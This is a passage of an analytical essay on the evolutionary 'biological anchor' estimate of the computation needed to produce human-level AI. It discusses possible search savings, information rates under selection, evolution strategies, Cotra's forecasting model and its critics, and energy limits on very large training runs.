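Experience rules out the smallest entry, 10^16 FLOP, because a home computer with a good graphics card can do that much computation in under an hour, and none has evolved a human-level mind. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude is believable only from a very detailed starting point, where much of the saving would come from using simpler neurons. Shulman and Bostrom also mention 30 orders of magnitude, which is roughly the gap between the top of their range and the fastest computer of the time. A clever search might have to save that much, but they don't predict that it would.

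### Rough sizes for the savings

Some of evolution's inefficiencies matter less than they seem to. An embryo that dies before it grows a nervous system adds no neural computation, so screening out lethal mutations would save little. Even if nine in ten animals with working brains carried a mutation that a programmer could recognise as fatal, leaving those animals out would cut the computation only by a factor of ten. Contests between parasites and immune systems add to the total only indirectly, by killing clever and stupid animals alike, which slows selection for intelligence.

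Shorter tests could save much more. Testing a fruit fly for 100 seconds, instead of simulating its thirty-day life, reduces the computation by a factor of 26,000. But short tests work only for abilities that show quickly. A 100-second test can't identify creatures that can learn a language over several years, unless some early sign predicts which ones will succeed.

The saving from a cleaner test depends on how noisy the natural one was. Suppose a slightly better brain raises an animal's chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 50.5%. To tell which brain is better by counting survivors, an observer needs roughly this many animals with each brain:

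n ≈ 2 (zσ/d)²

Here d is the difference between the two averages, σ is the random spread of individual results, and z is about 2 for the usual 95% confidence. With d = 0.005 and σ = 0.5, n is 80,000. In a test where the difference between the brains is as large as the random spread, n is only 8, so the engineer saves a factor of 10,000. This exaggerates evolution's disadvantage, though, because natural selection tests many genes in the same animals at once.

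Simulating smaller populations may save the most computation. Suppose a programmer simulates only the line of descent that led to humans, with populations of a million animals at first and 100,000 later. The populations and brain speeds below are rough assumptions.

| Period | Seconds | Animals alive at once | FLOP/s per brain | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 60 million years ago | 1.7 × 10^16 | 10^6 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^32 |
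| 60 to 6 million years ago | 1.7 × 10^15 | 10^6 | 10^13 | 2 × 10^34 |
| Last 6 million years | 2 × 10^14 | 10^5 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^34 |

The sum is about 4 × 10^34 FLOP, less than a two-millionth of Cotra's total. Nearly all of it comes from the last tenth of the history, when brains were large. The sum no longer includes the worms, which made up the whole of the original estimate.

This calculation leaves out the fact that a large population produces rare combinations of mutations more often. With a mutation rate of 10^-8 per base, a particular pair of new mutations occurs together in about one birth in 10^16. That happens about 100,000 times per generation among 10^21 worms, but only once in ten billion generations among a million animals. The small population can still acquire one mutation first and the other later, but this may take a very long time if the first is harmful on its own.

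The savings also overlap, so multiplying them all together would count some more than once. Shrinking the population and making the test less noisy both reduce the number of animals. A small population also needs a less noisy test, because luck averages out less across fewer animals.

Cotra believes that engineers could improve on natural selection in ways like these, but she left her estimate centred on 10^41 FLOP. She had omitted the precursors of true neurons, and she thought that simulating the earliest animals' DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She called leaving the estimate unchanged "an easy fudge" to make up for such omissions. There is no reason to expect the savings from better engineering to equal the omitted computation, so 10^41 FLOP is not a calculation of what an efficient artificial evolution would need.

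### How fast selection adds information to a genome

We can also judge evolution's efficiency by how much information natural selection can add to a genome in each generation. A bit, the unit of information, is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. In 1999, the physicist David MacKay used a simple model to study how fast selection adds information. Each genome in the model has G positions, each either good or bad. An animal's fitness F is the number of good positions, so every position contributes independently. In each generation, the population produces twice as many offspring as it can support, and the fitter half survives.

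Suppose first that the animals reproduce without sex, so that mutation is the only source of variation. Let f = F/G be the fraction of positions that are good, and δ the amount by which f exceeds one half. Each position flips with probability m. Since more than half the positions are already good, mutations do more harm than good on average and lower fitness by 2mGδ. They also make the offspring differ, and keeping the fitter half raises the average by about √(mG). The net gain per generation is:

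ΔF ≈ √(mG) − 2mGδ

Too little mutation leaves selection nothing to choose between, and too much destroys what earlier generations gained. At the best mutation rate, the gain is:

ΔF ≈ 1/(8δ)

When three-quarters of the positions are good, δ is 0.25 and the population gains half a good position per generation, regardless of the genome's length.

With sex, a child takes each position from one parent or the other. Mixing doesn't lower average fitness, but it produces children with many more or many fewer good positions than their parents, and selection keeps the better ones. The gain becomes:

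ΔF ≈ 0.62 √(G f(1 − f))

With sex, a genome of 10^8 positions, three-quarters of them good, gains about 2,700 good positions per generation, more than 5,000 times the gain without sex. If G is the number of positions, going from half good to entirely good takes about G generations without sex, or 100 million, and about 2.5√G with sex, or 25,000. The genome therefore gains an average of one bit per generation without sex and 4,000 bits with it.

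*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* claims that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit of information per generation. MacKay's model contradicts this, because it allows sexually reproducing populations, such as mammals, to gain more. The post's argument about maintenance is stronger. Copying a hundred million bases introduces about one error, and selection has to remove the harmful errors just to keep the information already in the genome. On this view, most selection preserves old adaptations and little of it produces new ones.

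MacKay's higher rate depends on positions contributing independently to fitness, but in real animals genes often work only in combination. A gene for a longer nerve may help an animal that also has a longer limb and harm one that does not, and sex separates such pairs as readily as it brings them together. Selection on brains is also only part of selection on the whole animal, so the brain's share of the information could be a small fraction of a bit per generation. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound on the rate and find that selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when it acts weakly on each of many positions. Many traits depend on a large number of genes with small effects, so evolution may be less wasteful of information than the one-bit limit suggests.

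The human genome has a capacity of about 6 × 10^9 bits. Dividing the evolutionary total by this number gives:

10^41 FLOP ÷ 6 × 10^9 bits ≈ 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP per bit

That is about 50 million times the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, for each bit. This ratio of FLOP to bits shows how little of the neural work ended up recorded in human genes. But it compares the work of all animals with the genome of one species. Much of that genome is also older than neurons, unrelated to brains or without a known function. If only 1% of the genome's capacity describes the brain, the ratio is a hundred times larger.

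The ratio also doesn't show how much computation an engineer would need per bit, because the difficulty of finding an answer depends on the feedback as well as on the answer's length. Suppose a lock has 40 switches, so the right setting contains 40 bits. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, finding that setting takes about 5 × 10^11 attempts on average. If the lock also displays how many switches are correct, someone can flip each switch in turn and open it after about 40 attempts.

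### What one trial can reveal

Gradient descent gets much more detailed feedback than the improved lock gives. Suppose a network has P parameters and uses each once. Running it on one example takes about 2P FLOP, and comparing its output with the right answer gives an error. Backpropagation then works backwards through the calculation to find how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error, which takes about 4P FLOP. For a total of about 6P FLOP, the programmer learns in which direction to adjust each parameter.

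To get the same information as backpropagation, a search that uses only the final score would have to change one parameter at a time and rerun the network after each change. That takes P runs, or 2P² FLOP. Backpropagation needs about 3,000 times less computation for the 10,000-parameter network that steered a simulated animal at the start of the report, and about 30 billion times less for a network with 10^11 parameters. This advantage grows with network size, even though the P adjustments provide far fewer than P bits of lasting information because they are partly redundant and differ from one example to the next.

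Cotra's example of what gradient-based training can do with little computation is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, which the nematodes in her estimate perform in a hundredth of a second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, she argues, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. The comparison is strong evidence that engineers can produce particular skills with far less computation than evolution did, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, since AlphaStar played one game and began by imitating human players.

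Backpropagation needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, and it has to trace every step between the two. Natural selection doesn't meet these conditions, because a gene affects an animal's number of offspring through years of growth, learning and encounters with other animals, and each birth or death is all or nothing. To calculate the gradient of reproductive success, a programmer would need a simulated world that allows gradients to be traced through it.

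Evolution and gradient descent also search different things, because natural selection changes a genome of about 750 megabytes instead of individual synapses. Cotra considers whether researchers could copy this by using fewer than a billion parameters to generate a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s. Each parameter would then account for more than ten million operations per second, whereas typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations each time they use a parameter. She sees very little evidence on whether gradient descent could search such a space, and notes that gradients might not be usable there at all. In that case, an engineer might have to use evolutionary methods for this part of the problem.

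### Evolutionary search with billions of parameters

Recent experiments show that those methods are better than their reputation. Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms that estimate a useful direction of change from many random variations. The programmer makes N copies of a model with parameters θ, adds a different random change σεₙ to each, and measures the reward each copy earns. With rewards rₙ rescaled to average zero, the update is:

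θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ rₙ εₙ

The model moves towards changes that led to high rewards and away from changes that led to low rewards. The constant α sets the size of the step.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. Researchers had long doubted that it could work on large models. Earlier experiments had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters or fewer, and a theoretical analysis from 2019 found that the number of trials can grow with the square of the number of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues trained their models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses basic arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For comparison, they trained the same models with two standard reinforcement learning methods. The table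 shows the percentage of puzzles that some of the models solved.

| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, even though the researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model and used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. *Beyond the Best Guess*, a later paper on the same method, more cautiously describes its results as competitive with reinforcement learning in mathematical reasoning and other areas.

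Surprisingly, 30 variations are enough. If the score changed equally easily in every direction, the agreement between the estimated and true gradients would be about √(N/P), where 1 means that they point the same way. For N = 30 variations and P = 8 × 10^9 parameters, this is 0.00006, so the update would be almost pure noise. Thirty are probably enough because only a small number of directions, r, have much effect on the score. Noise in the other directions then does little harm, and for small steps the search is slower than exact gradient descent by a factor of roughly r/N instead of P/N.

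A trained language model probably has a small r for a task like Countdown because it already learned arithmetic through gradient descent on human text and needs only small adjustments to use it well. Nothing in the experiment suggests that 30 variations per step could train such a model from random parameters. Reinforcement learning is also a weaker baseline than it sounds, since it too receives a single reward for a whole answer, which doesn't show which words helped. A network learning to predict text is given the correct answer for every word, so backpropagation keeps its full advantage there.

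Other researchers use language models to propose the mutations. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of computer programs. A language model reads some of the best ones and suggests changes, an automatic test scores the results, and the programs that score well join the collection. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

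AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions from a language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. ShinkaEvolve, a similar system that Sakana AI released in September 2025, needed about 150 to reach a record-level packing of circles in a square. The problems differ, so these numbers don't form a trend, but they are tiny for an evolutionary search. If a model with 10^11 parameters writes 1,000 words or word fragments per suggestion, each suggestion takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 5,000 suggestions take 10^18 FLOP.

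These systems avoid two of the inefficiencies on Shulman and Bostrom's list. The language model rarely proposes a change that obviously breaks the program, and it has learned which kinds of change tend to help. But it learned this from code and text that people wrote, and its training took far more computation than the search. An engineer who already has such a model does save computation, but that saving can't be subtracted from the computation needed to evolve intelligence from nerve nets, because the model that proposes the mutations is a product of human intelligence. Both systems also need a problem whose solutions can be tested automatically, and nobody has a test for general intelligence that is quick to run, reliable and hard to cheat.

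### Savings that stop at the environment

A better search reduces the computation for the environment only if it reduces the number or length of the trials. Smaller populations and shorter tests do this, since every animal removed takes its surroundings with it. Simpler neurons and faster training calculations don't. If the environment accounts for a fraction e of the total and the engineer makes the brains k times cheaper to run, the whole simulation becomes cheaper by a factor of:

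1 / (e + (1 − e)/k)

If brains and environment each take half the computation, reducing the computation for brains by a factor of k can at most halve the total, however large k is. If each nematode has a physically simulated body that takes 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s and a brain that takes 10^4 FLOP/s, eliminating the brain computation reduces the total by 0.005%.

Some savings in the search could increase the computation needed to simulate the environment. A clean test of a behaviour has to include situations where that behaviour matters, and a test of planning or cooperation may need other capable creatures. A narrow test can also reward tricks, as the hide-and-seek yard did, whereas an animal can't achieve reproductive success without leaving offspring.

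### Removing the wrong part

An engineer who leaves out part of evolution has to know that the part did not matter, and some of the apparent waste may have been useful. For example, one leading explanation for why sex persists is that it helps hosts keep ahead of their parasites. In MacKay's model, sex makes evolution thousands of times faster. An engineer who removed parasites to save computation could also remove the pressure that maintains sex, and so slow evolution down. The engineer could fix this by requiring the creatures to mix their genes, but only because biologists have noticed the connection.

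Harmful mutations can also be useful. In the Avida experiment described in the previous section, a program's most complex ability depended on a mutation that had cut its fitness by more than half. A filter that discarded every clearly harmful mutation would have blocked this route to the ability.

Simulating only the ancestors of humans relies on hindsight about which lineage to follow. Six hundred million years ago, nothing distinguished the worm-like animals whose descendants would include humans, and a programmer starting from similar creatures would not know which of many branches to keep. The figure of 4 × 10^34 FLOP assumes that the right branch is known from the start or that any branch would do. If only one in a thousand would succeed, and the programmer has to run each to the end, the expected total rises to 4 × 10^37 FLOP.

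Programmers could test some omissions on a small scale, for example by evolving simple abilities with and without parasites. If the ability to learn a maze evolved without parasites, they still wouldn't know whether a human mind could until someone had evolved one that way.

Each omission therefore saves computation but makes success less certain. Suppose an engineer makes ten changes, each of which reduces the computation tenfold and has a 90% chance of being harmless, independently of the others. Together they reduce 10^41 FLOP to 10^31, but the chance that all ten are harmless is 0.9^10, or 35%. Trying the short version first is still sensible, because if it fails the engineer has used only a ten-billionth of the computation the full version needs. But an engineer who can run only 10^31 FLOP could not go on to try the full version. Evolution's success on Earth does not guarantee that a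 process missing ten of its parts would also succeed, so the shortcuts can lower a best guess by many orders of magnitude without lowering the upper bound.

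## How the estimate has been used to forecast AI

The evolutionary estimate became widely known through Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, where it is the largest of six guesses at the computation needed to train such a system. Some readers treat 10^41 FLOP as a value that could turn out to be right, while others treat it as a limit that the true requirement is unlikely to exceed. An error in the figure matters far more to those who treat it as a limit.

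### From FLOP to a date

Cotra asked how much computation would be enough with the algorithms of 2020, and in which year someone could afford it. Epoch AI lists the three trends she projected:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, until it is a million times lower.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
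- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

The system becomes affordable in the first year t in which:

S(t) × B(t) × A(t) ≥ C

S is the money available, B is the FLOP that a dollar buys, A is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, and C is the FLOP required with 2020 algorithms. To estimate C, Cotra gave each of six anchors a wide probability distribution and weighted them by how likely she thought each was to be right.

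| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's work from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
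| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The work of all animal brains | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | none given | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain by 10^9 seconds of growing up to get 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because machines learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. She then lowered the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, since a company able to train a transformative system for a few million dollars would presumably have done it. This raised the anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

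For the three neural network anchors she multiplied:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation a model performs in one subjective second, the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in a second. H is the effective horizon length, meaning how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better. D is the number of such pieces of experience. Cotra set F at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the human brain, in a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters. If the network needs about one piece of experience per parameter, and each piece lasts a year, the total is:

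10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 10^38 FLOP

Feedback after half a minute would reduce this to about 10^32. Her median for the short horizon is a tenth of that, but she derived it from full distributions instead of single values. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor keeps the same F but replaces the 3 × 10^14 parameters with the 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of the human genome. Cotra doubted it because mice have genomes of about the same size. If genome size determined the cost of training, a model that picks up new games as quickly as a person would have cost only about $2 million. Nobody had managed to build one.

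The evolution anchor requires no assumption about the size of the model. It would apply if engineers searched about as inefficiently as natural selection did. The figure of 10^41 FLOP comes from the nematode count, but Cotra kept it partly because of the other anchors. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude to allow for better engineering would have put it below the long-horizon anchor. That seemed strange to her, because the evolution anchor is meant for a world in which training works less well than gradient descent. Her use of 10^41 as a likely value is therefore partly a judgement about where the pessimistic end of the range should lie.

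### When evolution becomes affordable

Cotra's trends allow a rough calculation of how much computation a future project could buy. AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP cost about $1 million, or $1 per 10^17 FLOP. After a millionfold fall in price, $1 would buy 10^23 FLOP. If the largest economy grows to $100 trillion, 1% of it would be $1 trillion, enough to pay for 10^35 FLOP.

That is still a million times too little, so better algorithms have to cut the computation required by a factor of a million. This means halving it 20 times, which takes 40 to 60 years at Cotra's rates, while the price of computation takes about 50 years to halve 20 times. The evolution anchor therefore becomes affordable between about 2070 and 2080, if her limit on algorithmic progress allows a millionfold saving.

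Karnofsky states the result more strongly, writing that on Cotra's projections it will be affordable by 2100 to perform as many computations as all animals in history combined. If the price of computation stops falling after six orders of magnitude, this is true only of computation measured in 2020 equivalents. The calculation above involves 10^35 actual operations, which better methods make as useful as 10^41 operations would have been with 2020 methods.

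This assumption is reasonable for a forecast, but it weakens the bound, because a run with only a millionth of the operations no longer repeats the process that produced intelligence on Earth.

The same calculation gives a later date if replaying evolution takes more computation. The table uses the same $1 trillion budget and two of the higher totals from earlier sections.

| Replay cost with 2020 methods | Saving needed from algorithms | Year reached |
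|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP, nematode count | 10^6 | 2070 to 2080 |
| 10^45 FLOP, with a simulated body for every worm | 10^10 | 2086 to 2120 |
| 4 × 10^47 FLOP, Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 4 × 10^12 | 2104 to 2146 |

These dates assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace for up to 126 years, so the last row is better read as "not this century".

### What an error does to a forecast and to a bound

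In Cotra's forecast, the probability of transformative AI by year t is a weighted sum:

P(t) = Σ wᵢ × P(anchor i is affordable by t)

The evolution anchor has a weight of 10% in Cotra's forecast, so it can contribute at most ten percentage points to the probability of transformative AI by any date. According to Epoch AI, the forecast gives about 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. If replaying evolution required too much computation to be feasible and the 10% moved to "none of these", the 2100 figure would fall to 68% at worst. The 2050 figure would fall by less than five points, because the computation available by then would still be below the anchor's median, and less than half of the anchor's probability would have been counted. An error of six orders of magnitude in the evolutionary estimate barely changes Cotra's central date.

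If the estimate is too low, someone who uses it as a bound can lose their whole argument. A sceptic might distrust every analogy between brains and neural networks, but accept that simulated evolution would work and that people could afford it by 2100. If the replay takes 10^47 FLOP, this sceptic no longer has a reason to expect transformative AI this century. If the estimate is too high, the bound is still valid, whereas correcting the error in the weighted sum would bring the forecast forward a little.

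In an online discussion of Sempere's objection that the estimate omits the environment, participants disagreed about how people normally used the estimate. One had assumed that everybody treated the anchor as a loose upper limit. He thought a few extra orders of magnitude for the environment would hardly matter, and was surprised that some people put a lot of probability on the anchor. Sempere replied that it had been an unusually forceful argument for people otherwise sceptical about AI this century, and that the error mattered for them.

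Cotra put the chance that transformative AI would require more computation than the evolution anchor at about 10%, and never claimed that the anchor was a strict upper bound. She considered 25% defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. Her calculation assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century in the 10% of cases above the anchor. Raising that 10% to 25% and shrinking the other weights in proportion lowers her probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 78% to 65%.

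Part of her case for such a low number rests on the size of the training run rather than on biology. 10^41 FLOP would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020, on far more data than existing trends suggest it would need. She doubted that even experts could be confident that such a run would fail, since hardly any of them had ever considered one. This is a fair argument against confident pessimism, but it does not show that the run would succeed. It would also apply equally to 10^40 or 10^42 FLOP, so it depends little on the evolution estimate.

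Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, and would have trouble understanding anyone who gave less than one in three for 2100. One of his reasons for that last figure is that people could afford to run evolution's computation by then. Another is that researchers would have eighty years to find other methods, collect data and work on any remaining obstacles. His conclusion would still hold if replaying evolution took much more computation, though it would have less support. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers, he calls Cotra's forecast the most informative he knows of, but says its many assumptions make it less reliable.

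### Environments, and time that money cannot buy

The projected fall from 10^41 to 10^35 FLOP assumes that every part of the simulation benefits from better algorithms. Cotra's main evidence for the rate was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. Classifying images doesn't involve simulating a world, and a commenter in the same discussion pointed out that such results don't show how quickly the computation needed to simulate environments will fall.

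If methods for simulating the environment improve more slowly than methods for simulating brains, the environment can come to dominate the total. Suppose that each takes 10^41 FLOP with 2020 methods. After fifty years of halving every 2.5 years, the brains take 10^35. If the environment halves only every ten years, it still takes 3 × 10^39, and the computation for the whole simulation has fallen by a factor of about 60 instead of a million. Even an environment that began at 1% of the brains' computation would then take 300 times as much as they do. Cheaper hardware helps both parts, but physics engines can gain only once from the move to graphics processors. Cotra's spreadsheet lets users enter a separate rate for each anchor, but they still need evidence for the rate they choose for evolution.

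Running time is a different kind of limit, because a larger budget buys more processors but doesn't make one step finish sooner. A run with total computation C, on machines that together perform R FLOP/s, takes at least:

max(C/R, n × s)

Here n is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and s is the time each step takes. At 10^33 FLOP/s, 10^41 FLOP would take about three years, but the 10^19 steps of the earlier example would still take 300,000 years. To finish in ten years, the machines would have to complete a step every 3 × 10^-11 seconds. Light travels about a centimetre in that time, so processors in a planet-sized simulation could not exchange data that fast unless they were almost touching.

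Simulating evolution would take less time if a short test of each creature were enough. If evolution took 600 million generations, and each creature's brain had to run for only 100 seconds, running the generations one after another would take 6 × 10^10 seconds of simulated time. At a thousand times the speed of life, that would take about two years.

Cotra's long-horizon anchor has a milder form of this limit. If a model needs a year of experience for each piece of feedback, training it in real time would take too long. She therefore expected researchers to run it thousands of times a second, rather than the few times a second that would match human speed. For evolution, someone may be able to pay for the computation decades before the run could finish.

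### Objections and revisions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, rejected this way of forecasting AI in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary dialogues with forecasters. One unnamed forecaster estimated around 2006 that evolution took roughly 10^43 operations, and concluded that AI was far away. Yudkowsky objects that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for one to predict the other. He points out that a brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

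He argues that the date of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be plotted on a graph. Because researchers rarely lose knowledge, an estimate based on a method that requires no understanding of minds, such as repeating evolution, will almost certainly look too high later. He therefore calls the 2006 figure a predictable "directional overestimate" and mocks the idea that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

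This is a good argument against using 10^41 as a likely value, and it is stronger because Cotra chose not to adjust the figure for better engineering. It weakens the upper bound much less, because an upper bound is supposed to be an overestimate. The bound also rests on the claim that a particular method would work, unlike the comparison with 20 watts, which rests on a resemblance between brains and computers. To defeat the bound, a critic has to show that the method could fail with the stated amount of computation, as Sempere and Lin argued.

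In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn kept Cotra's framework but changed the inputs. He thought transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2025 and 2040. He appears to have cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to about 3%, but he advised readers to mostly ignore his weights because he had also used them to allow for wars, pandemics and other disruptions outside the model. Moving seven percentage points from one anchor to the others can change the forecast probability for any year by at most seven points. His doubts about the trends mattered more. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, and he thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving times instead of ranges.

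Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the dispute twice. Yudkowsky's subtitle had called biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works", and Alexander subtitled his first review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work". For his retrospective in February 2026, he had five years of data to compare with the forecast. By 2022, Cotra had brought her own central estimate forward to 2040.

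Astral Codex Ten relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI to check Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that rate multiplies effective computation by 140,000 instead of 600. Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year rather than by 30%. Cotra had warned that she had studied this input least. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030, instead of 2043 with his original inputs.

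The evolution anchor contributed almost nothing to the forecast's error. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a model with only a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days would have given nearly the same dates. (He misremembers the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but this doesn't affect his argument.) Cotra's forecast of the 2050s would have been about equally wrong had she used 10^38 or 10^44 FLOP, so its record provides very little evidence about the quality of the evolutionary estimate.

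He thinks Yudkowsky was right that AI would come sooner than Cotra's central date, but not for the reason Yudkowsky emphasised. No new paradigm had replaced the training of large networks by 2026, but existing methods had improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

### Present training runs

In its 2022 summary of Cotra's forecast, Epoch AI compared 10^41 FLOP with the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Google's language model PaLM, which is almost 17 orders of magnitude less. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 200 times as much as PaLM but still 14 orders of magnitude below 10^41. In 50 seconds, the nematodes in Cotra's estimate would perform as much computation as Grok 4's training took.

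Energy shows what the remaining gap means. Current AI processors perform roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule at the low precision used for training, so 10^41 FLOP would take:

10^41 FLOP ÷ 10^12 FLOP per joule = 10^29 J

The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so this is about 170 million years of present consumption, or 25,000 years of all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Physics does not rule the computation out. A machine that worked at the Landauer limit at room temperature and erased 100 bits per FLOP would need 3 × 10^22 joules, or about fifty years of world energy use, though no existing design is nearly that efficient.

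Even the 10^35 FLOP that Cotra's trends would make affordable requires very efficient machines. To perform that much computation in one year with 1% of the world's energy, machines would need to do almost 2 × 10^16 FLOP per joule, which is 17,000 times today's efficiency and within a factor of about 200 of the ideal machine's. If the computation used for training kept growing at its recent rate of 3.6 times a year on present processors, after eleven years a single training run would use as much energy as the whole world now uses in a year, and would still fall short of 10^41 FLOP by a factor of more than a hundred million.

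AI systems have learned to do a good deal with much less computation. The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. By May 2026 METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, about the longest that its current tasks can measure reliably. Alexander takes the METR results to rule out Cotra's shortest horizon, since systems got past tasks lasting seconds without transforming the economy. But Cotra's horizon measures how much experience one piece of feedback requires during training, not the length of the tasks a finished system can do. Networks that learned largely by predicting the next word now complete tasks that take people hours, which is closer to what one would expect from the short-horizon anchor.

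These results count heavily against evolution's total as a forecast. Suppose someone starts with Cotra's 10% for the evolution anchor, and thinks such abilities at 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP had a 5% chance of appearing if the anchor is right and a 50% chance otherwise. The probability of the anchor falls to:

(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 1%

The 5% and 50% are only illustrative. Someone who expects present methods to stall before becoming transformative would choose numbers closer together and keep more of the original 10%. But the stall would have to be unusual for the requirement to be fourteen orders of magnitude above systems that already do a day or two of skilled work.

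None of this tests whether rerunning evolution would take 10^41 FLOP. Language models start from a network that people designed, learn by gradient descent, and train on text written by humans, so their training uses the results of evolution instead of repeating the search. Grok 4 would have taken the same computation to train and performed just as well whether rerunning evolution takes 10^35 FLOP or 10^47. Evidence about the rerun has to come from populations that begin with simple nervous systems and no human data.
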